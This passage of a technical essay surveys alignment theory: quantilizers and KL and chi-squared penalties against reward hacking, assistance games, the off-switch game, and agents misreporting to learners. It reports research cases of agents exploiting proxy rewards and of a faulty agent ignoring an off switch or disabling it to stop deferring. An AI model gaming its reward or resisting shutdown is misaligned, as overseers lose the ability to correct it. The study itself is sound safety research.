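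| Fraction $q$ | Drives off with the parcel | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.541 | 0.540 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as $q$ shrinks. The true reward is highest near $q = 0.01$, where it is slightly below the 0.9 that the robot could earn by always phoning first.

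Taylor proved that no other strategy earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer under the same guarantee, which keeps expected harm within $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, whatever the harm turns out to be. Because all the harm could come from a single action, a strategy with this guarantee can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward within this limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, starting from the top.

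An agent that aims only for a good enough result might still build a maximiser to get it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. If workers would hand their job to a maximiser once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in 10,000.

The same cap limits what the agent can discover. If people would think of some excellent design once in a trillion attempts, the agent needs a $q$ of about $10^{-12}$ to choose it reliably, and the bound then allows harm to grow a trillionfold. The agent never takes an action that has zero probability under the trusted distribution. A trusted distribution that predicts one person's next action very accurately may also put nearly all its probability on a single choice, which leaves the quantilizer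 little to select from.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, and a worker would take each with probability 0.001. The worker would complete the sequence with probability $10^{-15}$. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.01$ could take each with probability 0.1, so it could complete the sequence with probability $10^{-5}$, ten billion times higher. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a form of independence between the costs.

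It also matters whether the proxy overrates or underrates actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that Taylor's guarantee needs a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Without one, an action worth 1,000 more than its score can offset another worth 1,000 less. The trusted distribution then looks fine on average, but its top fraction may contain only the bad action. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but never overrates one by more than a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, and a quantilizer in between has a worse one.

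Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people playing three simple games. In one, the proxy measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an agent that maximised it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three games, but they did better than plain imitation only in the hopping game and somewhat worse in the other two. The theorem's conditions held only in one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilizers had to learn the top fraction from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the agent in the theorem.

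### The penalty used in training language models

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually apply a softer limit. They start from a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which can already follow instructions, and look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

for each query, where $r(y)$ is the learned reward for response $y$. The second term, known as KL regularisation, lowers the score of a policy that departs from the base model, and $\lambda$ sets how much. The best policy under this objective is

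$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response scores 2 points more than another, training multiplies its relative probability by about 7 when $\lambda = 1$, and by about 490 million when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out exactly how much reward this policy gains. Rearranging the formula gives $r(y) = \lambda\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)) + \lambda\ln Z$. Averaging this under the new policy, and subtracting its average under the base model, cancels the last term and leaves

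$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] = \lambda\left[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

For example, suppose the base model gives two responses equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time, which raises the average reward by 0.23. Earlier work gave only an upper bound on the gain, proportional to the square root of the first divergence. Developers can estimate the new limit before training, usually from fewer than a thousand base-model responses per query.

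In experiments on summarising posts and avoiding harmful answers, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with this limit. PPO and another common training method, GRPO, stayed well below it. The third method, best-of-$N$, draws $N$ responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It came close to the limit at every value of $N$ up to 10,000. Best-of-$N$ is also similar to the quantilizer, because it makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as under the base model. Best-of-100 therefore satisfies the same harm bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, though the developer must generate a hundred responses to get one.

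These gains are in the proxy reward that developers train on, so a method closer to the limit collects more of it for the same departure from the base model. The formula exponentiates errors in that reward. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, the response's weight is multiplied by 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and by 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a proxy grows as $\lambda$ falls.

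Light penalties are dangerous when the proxy gives its highest score to a bad response, but they can do little harm when it ranks the responses correctly. Suppose the proxy scores the two responses above at 0.5 and 0 instead of 1 and 0. Compared with training on the true reward, training on this proxy lowers the principal's true reward by 0.11 at $\lambda = 1$ but by less than 0.01 at $\lambda = 0.1$, where the agent gives the better response almost every time under either reward.

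Averaging several reward models can reduce the errors. The same paper proves that the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models if their errors average to zero. Averaging doesn't help with an error that all the models share, such as a preference for hidden failures learned from evaluators who couldn't see them.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

KL divergence depends on an average of log probabilities, so a policy can make a very rare response far more likely with little increase in the divergence, as long as the response remains uncommon. If the base model produces some group of responses with probability $t$ and the new policy raises this to a small $p$, the divergence is roughly $p\ln(p/t)$.

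Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates a response by more than $x$ falls as $1/x^2$. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of $10^{-8}$. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains at least 100 points of proxy reward for a divergence of about 0.13. If it instead produces responses with errors above a million 0.1% of the time, it gains at least 1,000 points for a divergence of about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its responses are the same as before, so the principal gains almost nothing. If large errors are much rarer, with a chance that falls as $e^{-x}$, each extra point of reward requires about one unit of divergence, and a large enough $\lambda$ removes the incentive to seek out these errors.

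Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the base model. When errors are light-tailed, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as developers loosen the penalty. Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. However, they warn that heavy-tailed distributions are common in other fields and that future rewards could have them.

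A quantilizer limits the damage either way. With $q = 0.01$, it could raise the probability of those million-point errors from $10^{-12}$ to at most $10^{-10}$. It might still gain nothing useful if errors determined which responses ranked highest.

### Staying where the proxy works

*Correlated Proxies* gives an example of a proxy that works only for ordinary behaviour. Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained in a simulator to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

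This suggests that the penalty should apply to unusual situations as well as unusual actions. In the paper's glucose simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, which hardly changes its actions, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares the shares of discounted time, $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$, that the two policies spend on each action in each state. It measures the difference with the $\chi^2$ divergence,

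$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}\right] - 1$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy concentrates on rare behaviour. If a robot always does what the base policy did once in 10,000 attempts, its KL divergence from the base policy is only 9.2, but its $\chi^2$ divergence is 9,999.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let $\Delta$ and $\hat\Delta$ be the changes in true and proxy reward per step, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. If the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

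$$\Delta \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For the delivery robot without the phone calls, $\rho$ is 0.9998. The bound allows true reward to fall by up to 0.5 if the robot always drives off with the parcel, and by up to 0.005 if it does so 1% of the time. In both cases, true reward falls by the full amount allowed. The guarantee therefore weakens as the agent moves away from the base policy.

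Researchers had already measured what happens in language models when training goes too far. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published curves in which true reward first rose and then fell as a model moved away from its base, with a large reward model standing in for true human judgement. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same kind of stand-in for its language-model test, alongside four simulations. These are the median true rewards from five training runs, where higher is better:

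| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

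Training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy every time. The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented this in all five tasks, but how much the agent improved varied widely. In the glucose task, it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, and no penalty the researchers tried exceeded about 21%. Penalising visits and penalising actions are equivalent for a chatbot that gives single responses, but they differ once an agent holds long conversations or uses tools.

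The figures somewhat overstate how well each penalty works, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer can't see the true reward and would have to choose the strength some other way. The theory suggests a value, but computing it requires knowing $\rho$. The stand-in for true reward was also imperfect. The researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit it too, so they didn't train the language model on it directly.

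### How much pressure is right?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues also ask whether a reward with much less information than their bound requires for safety can still help an agent that optimises gently. Their agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. A KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ then limits how far it departs from this mixture, so the optimisation pressure is $1/\lambda$.

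A theorem called Goldilocks' law covers finite sets of policies and outcomes. It assumes that some of the starting policies may be better than others. Under that assumption, no matter how few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better on average than the starting policies.

The proof uses the proxy $\hat r = \eta r^* + \text{noise}$, which contains as little information about the true reward $r^*$ as one likes if $\eta$ is small enough. Let $V$ be the agent's expected true reward. As pressure rises from zero, $V$ at first changes at the rate

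$$\left.\frac{dV}{d(1/\lambda)}\right|_{1/\lambda = 0} = \eta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value of the starting policies})\right]$$

This is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure helps.

The theorem gives designers very little guidance. Its proof uses a specially chosen proxy whose errors are random noise, whereas real evaluators make systematic mistakes. The theorem also doesn't determine how much pressure is best or how much there is to gain. Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 1 and the other 0, with $\eta = 0.01$ and noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Even an agent that fully maximises this proxy picks the better policy only 50.3% of the time. More pressure is always better in this example, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the best level lies in the middle. The claim that too much pressure is dangerous rests on a separate result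 about information, which has stronger assumptions.

A designer can't work out the right limit from the proxy either. For the delivery robot, $q = 0.01$ works well because 1% of runs include a phone call and thefts are a hundred times rarer. If thefts had made up 1% of the recorded runs, the same setting would make the robot steal every parcel. The designer could loosen the limit in steps and have people check the results each time, but that works only for damage they can see and she can reverse.

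### Would competition remove the limit?

*Explained simply quantilizers* points out that the operator can make a quantilizer more effective and riskier by changing the percentage of top actions it picks from. A developer losing customers to a less cautious rival can do this, so a limit that depends on each developer's restraint may not last.

How serious this objection is depends on what customers can observe. If they notice missing parcels, competition favours the safer setting, because a delivery firm that moves from $q = 0.01$ to $q = 0.001$ will lose business when its success rate drops from 89% to 81%. But if they compare firms by scanned labels, the riskier firm looks slightly better, at 91% against 90%. Rare disasters are the hardest case. The same move lets expected harm grow tenfold, yet the firm may operate for years without an accident, and outsiders may be the ones harmed when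 one happens. For such harms the objection seems right. One developer's restraint isn't a reliable safety measure, and a limit would probably have to bind all competitors.

A method that gave up less value would be easier to keep using. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining an agent also limits what it can achieve. They suggest that the agent should keep learning what the designer wants while it works, partly by asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

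## Can an agent that is unsure of the goal still reach the best joint result?

An agent that keeps learning what its principal wants needs a reason to ask her and to accept correction. It has one in an assistance game, where the two share a reward that only she knows at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is also known as an assistance game. A hidden parameter $\theta$ determines the reward, and the human and robot start with the same probabilities over its possible values. At each step, both see the state of the world, both act, and both receive $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Because they share this reward, a robot helping someone who drinks coffee every morning is rewarded when she gets coffee, whereas a robot that learned her reward by watching her and adopted it as its own would be rewarded for getting coffee itself.

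This also makes the human's behaviour part of the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning takes her demonstrations as given, whereas an assistance game looks for the best joint policy,

$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

so learning the reward matters only as far as it improves the result, and the human may do better by teaching than by simply doing the task well.

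In an example from the same paper, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If she did so here, the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot responds with 50 of each and the total is 51. In the best joint policy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although working alone she would do so only at $\theta = 1/2$.

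Finding the best joint policy is easier than in most games with hidden information, because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to one for a single decision-maker, whose hidden state combines the state of the world with $\theta$. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. But the reduction assumes that somebody can program both players, which they admit is infeasible with a person. They left the question of how two separate learners would arrive at matching policies for later work.

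### When is it worth deferring?

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot has a plan but doesn't know its value to her, $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. If she allows a plan of value $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot gains

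$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two options.

Suppose a warehouse robot plans to rearrange the shelves. It believes the change is worth 4 to its principal with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, so acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot instead waits for the principal's decision, and she always decides correctly, she allows the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 2.8 on average, and the gain of 1.8 equals the expected damage she prevents.

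Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, the robot's gain from waiting is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This result requires the human's decision to depend on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to prefer waiting.

Now let her make the wrong choice with probability $e$, and let $p$ be the robot's probability that the plan is harmful. As long as acting at once is better than doing nothing, the gain from waiting is $6p(1-e) - 4(1-p)e$:

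| Probability of harm, $p$ | Human never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | −0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.11 | −0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.34 | −1.15 |

If the principal errs 10% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it estimates the chance of harm at below about 7%. Sometimes we would want this. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

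The paper also applies the noisy-choice formula to her decision, so that she allows the plan with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. Here a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her choice responds to $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. With $\mu = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, a robot that is certain of $U$ loses 0.27 by waiting, one with $\sigma = 2$ gains about 0.21, and the break-even point is near $\sigma = 1.4$.

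Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. A robot that underrates its own evidence defers more readily, but it also proposes worse plans, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from.

### Wrong priors and finished learning

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that this incentive disappears if the agent's model contains an error. His agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent use $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty agent expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action and takes it whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the human gets −50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected result. She gets at most 2 in the other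 cases, so her expected result is negative whatever she does.

Carey then adds an off switch that the principal can use after the agent has started on the risky action. The switch makes no difference, because the faulty agent is still unsure about $\theta$ but expects to gain by carrying on under both values, so it ignores the instruction. If the designers instead hard-code the agent to obey, the principal can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky one. She then earns 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

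Hard-coding shutdown works only if the agent can't get around the switch. Carey considers rewarding the agent for accepting a shutdown, but a large reward also makes a sound agent shut down. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have received works if avoiding the switch has a small downside for the agent, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

This objection doesn't refute the off-switch theorems, because they assume that the robot's beliefs are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But Carey is right that a shutdown button is for cases in which the other safeguards have failed, and an error in the prior is one of those cases. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should under four conditions: the agent can infer the model's hidden variable from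 its observations, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows what the human has observed, and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online wiki on alignment, raises a different objection. An agent that defers because the human knows more about its goal may do better to learn the goal by observing her and then stop deferring. If the warehouse robot's principal errs 10% of the time, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 2.34. The expected value would be 2.8 if the robot could disable the switch, watch her until it knew whether the new shelving would suit her, and then decide for itself. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges this limitation of its model, in which her decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

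One reply is that a robot that has learned her wishes correctly no longer needs to defer. She gets the 2.8 too, and her mistakes no longer reduce her payoff. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the learning ends at the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical agent that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It might readily ask about the colour but never reconsider the paperclips.

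Both objections therefore depend on whether the agent's prior includes the true reward and whether the evidence can identify it. Behaviour alone often can't. Uncertainty about the goal helps an agent with a sound prior reach a better result, but it doesn't protect the principal if the prior is wrong, so she would still want a switch that works whatever the agent believes.

### Two learners who must find each other

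Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, take up the coordination problem and present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Before play begins, nature fixes a sequence of preferences $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$. Each round then has three steps:

1. The human sees $\theta_t$ and takes an action.
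2. The assistant sees her action but not $\theta_t$, and responds with an action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the two actions and on $\theta_t$.

A human policy $\pi_H$ assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ assigns a response to each human action. Assistance regret compares what the two earned with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

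$$R^{\alpha}_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A;\theta_t)\ -\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)};\theta_t\big)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the standard is the best joint policy itself.

Computation is one difficulty. With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each action the human might take. The human picks the entry that best suits her current preference. Adding an entry never hurts her, but it helps less the more entries the menu already has. These diminishing returns, called submodularity, allow fast algorithms to find a fairly good menu.

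How good is easiest to see when her actions serve only as $k$ different signals. The assistant can then prepare $k$ responses, each of which satisfies some of her wishes. Suppose it builds the menu by repeatedly adding the response that satisfies the most wishes still unmet. Each addition closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best menu's score, so after $k$ additions the share of the gap that remains is at most

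$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k < \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

The menu therefore satisfies at least $1 - 1/e$ times as many wishes as the best menu, or about 63%. The paper's algorithm is more elaborate because it has to handle preferences that arrive one at a time and actions that also affect the reward, but it guarantees the same fraction.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP. This equality would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proof relies on a known result that it is too hard, in general, to tell whether some choice of $k$ smaller sets covers all the items in a larger set or every choice covers at most slightly more than 63% of them. An assistant with a better guarantee could be used to tell these cases apart.

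A guarantee of 63% of the best joint result can be worth very little. In the game with items A and B and a safe option C, the best joint policy earned 0.9 per round, and 63% of that is 0.57. An assistant can earn 0.6 by delivering C every time without finding out anything. The barrier doesn't apply to that game because it is small enough to solve exactly by checking every pair of policies. For large games, the barrier concerns the worst case, and particular kinds of game may be much easier.

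Coordination is the other difficulty, because each player is learning while the other changes. In the paper's solution, the human calculates which pair of policies the two should be using and plays her half of it, changing it only rarely. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each of her actions and adapts quickly when the best response changes. If she switches policy $S$ times, the assistant loses on the order of $\sqrt{TS}$ while catching up. The human's algorithm switches about $\sqrt{T}$ times, which gives

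$$\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}$$

up to logarithmic factors and the numbers of actions. The losses are smaller if the two agree beforehand on a code in which a short string of her actions specifies the assistant's next policy. The assistant then doesn't have to rediscover the policy by trial and error, and regret grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate. Whether two players without a code can match it is an open question.

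Suppose the principal and agent have ten actions each, the logarithms are natural, and the unspecified constants equal 1. The first bound then drops below the number of rounds only after about 150 trillion rounds, compared with about 2.7 billion with a code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so actual learning could be much faster.

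These guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- The human follows a suitable algorithm too, and hers is the more demanding one. She has to optimise over all her past preferences and keep to the resulting policy even when another action would earn more against the assistant's current behaviour.
- Both players receive the common reward, and the assistant observes it after every round. It never has to rely on a proxy.
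- The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, and no round affects the next, so there are no traps.

The result can fail without the condition on preferences. Suppose there are three possible wishes, the human has two signals, and the assistant earns 1 if it guesses the wish and 0 otherwise. The best pair of policies in hindsight gives each of the two most common wishes its own signal and earns an average of at least 2/3 per round. An opponent who knows how the human and the assistant have behaved so far can always choose a wish that they will get right at most half the time. They therefore fall short of the best pair by an average of at least 1/6 per round, however long they play.

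With $N$ wishes and $N-1$ signals, the shortfall is at least $(N-2)/(2N)$ per round. The same argument also rules out the 63% guarantee when there are five or more wishes. With ten wishes, for example, the best pair earns at least 0.9, 63% of which is 0.57, but the players earn at most 0.5. A principal whose tastes shift in response to her assistant's suggestions is a less perfect opponent, and her changes may be easier to learn, but the theorem for fixed sequences doesn't cover her.

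### Reading an action as a signal

Some assistance games don't need a long period of learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are in place and each player has one left. Shape 1 needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

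A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. If she wants shape 1, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants shape 2, she is equally likely to start at the side or on top. When the robot sees a block at the side, its probability for shape 1 therefore rises from $b$ to

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below 1/3, the result is still below one half, so the robot completes shape 2. A block on top also makes it complete shape 2, so nothing the human can do will get her shape 1.

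In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method, pragmatic-pedagogic best response, the robot reasons one step further. It assumes that the human expects to work with a somewhat noisy literal robot and that she picks the action that will get the best response from it. If she wanted shape 2, she would place her block on top, where it couldn't be mistaken for part of shape 1. So if she places it at the side, the robot becomes certain after that one action that she wants shape 1, whatever it believed before.

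They prove that, as both players approach perfect rationality, this reasoning achieves the best result possible with full knowledge of the goal in games they call action-separable. In these games, every goal has its own signals, and sending them doesn't reduce the reward. The computation is quick, taking time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player. But the proof requires at least as many human actions as goals, so it excludes the hard cases behind the 63% barrier, which have too few signals for the number of goals. The experiments cover only the two-shape example, and they calculate what the robot would believe without testing whether people would signal this way.

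That matters because the robot can misread someone who doesn't follow the convention. Suppose shape 1 has a prior probability of 0.2. The average joint rewards are then:

| Robot | Human chooses her action as a signal | Human acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 if she signals and loses 0.4 if she doesn't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work questioned pragmatic robots for their sensitivity to such assumptions. They answer that a robot that responds more strongly to her actions gives her more control over the outcome. This answer is convincing for a regular user, who can learn that a block at the side always produces shape 1, but less so for a stranger who uses the robot once.

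### When asking has a price

In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024), the agent has to learn about the world as well as about the human, and every question costs 1. Imagine that it chooses among couriers. Courier $a$ delivers early with an unknown probability $\phi_a$, and an unknown $\theta_a$ measures how much the principal likes an early delivery from that courier. The expected reward is

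$$\phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a)$$

If $\phi_a = 0.9$ and $\theta_a = 0.8$, this comes to 0.74. The agent sees when parcels arrive but never sees the reward, so it can learn about $\theta_a$ only by asking.

Several natural strategies have regret that grows in proportion to time. An agent that asks once every hundred steps forever loses at least 0.01 per step on average. One that explores for a fixed period and then stops may settle on the wrong courier and never find out. Thompson sampling is even less suited to this problem. It takes only actions that might be the best available, and asking is never the best action because it loses 1. The agent therefore never asks, learns nothing about what the principal likes, and keeps choosing couriers at random.

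Jeon and Van Roy recommend information-directed sampling, which at each step minimises

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret of the step})^2}{\text{information gained}}$$

Suppose using the courier that looks best falls short of the optimum by 0.2 on average and yields 0.001 units of information, while asking falls short by 1.2 and yields 0.05. The ratios of squared shortfall to information are 40 and 28.8, so asking is better because its ratio is lower. The method can also randomise, and here it would ask about 16% of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 15. As the agent learns more and answers become less informative, it asks less often.

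They prove that its regret over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal{A}|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts both the options and the questions. This is sublinear, although with 16 options and 16 questions the bound stays above the number of steps until about step 23 billion. In a simulation of that size, averaged over ten random problems, regret grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, much more slowly than the bound allows. Agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 steps before settling on an option still missed the best one in a significant number of cases.

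Unlike the assistant in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game, this agent approaches the best result possible with full knowledge without ever observing the reward. It can do so because the human in this model is very easy to learn from. Her preferences never change, and the agent knows in advance exactly how the probability of each of her answers depends on them.

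## Does a faithful agent serve its principal best against other agents?

In an assistance game, the agent's only partner shares its goal, but in a market, several principals may each send a learning agent, and the agents adapt to each other. Even if each agent pursues exactly the goal its principal reported, a principal can do better by reporting a false one.

### What no-regret learners converge to

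Suppose that the same agents play the same game many times. Let $a_i^t$ be agent $i$'s action in round $t$, $a_{-i}^t$ the actions of the others, and $u_i$ agent $i$'s payoff. Game theorists usually compare the agent with the best single action in hindsight:

$$R_i^T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\right]$$

An agent is a no-regret learner if this regret is sublinear. A common example is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which gives higher probability to actions that would have done better so far.

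If all the agents are no-regret learners, their record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed action if the others did not change how they play. This condition is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and each plays a best reply to the others.

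Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example from a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two bidders each value the item at 1. They always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability. If a coin toss settles ties, each wins half the time and earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\,(1 + 0.54 + 0.36 + 0.27) \approx 0.271$$

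If one bidder switches to a fixed bid, a bid just above 0 wins a quarter of the auctions and earns nearly 0.25. Bids just above 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 win half, three quarters and all of the auctions, respectively, and each earns nearly 0.27. No fixed bid earns more than 0.271, so neither bidder has any regret.

If both bidders always bid 1, they also have no regret, but they earn nothing. So low regret alone doesn't determine whether a principal gets 0.271 or 0. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) prove in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that any coarse correlated equilibrium is the limit of play by some set of no-regret learners. Low regret doesn't ensure that play converges either, because if a game has two such equilibria, the average play of some no-regret learners alternates between them forever, in longer and longer phases.

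A more basic limitation is that the formula holds the other agents' actions fixed. It calculates what a different action would have earned against the moves the others actually made, but those moves were responses to the agent's own behaviour. If the agent had behaved differently, the others would have learned to act differently too. The regret formula for a single environment avoids this problem because it reruns the whole history under the better policy, which lets the environment respond.

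### Lying to one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan turn this observation into a game between the principals, which they call the meta-game. Each principal $i$ has a true type $s_i$, which determines her payoffs, and reports a type $p_i$ to her agent. The agents then play for $T$ rounds, each minimising regret according to the type it received. Her result in the meta-game uses her true payoffs:

$$U_i(s_i, p_1, \dots, p_n) = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s_i, a^t)\right]$$

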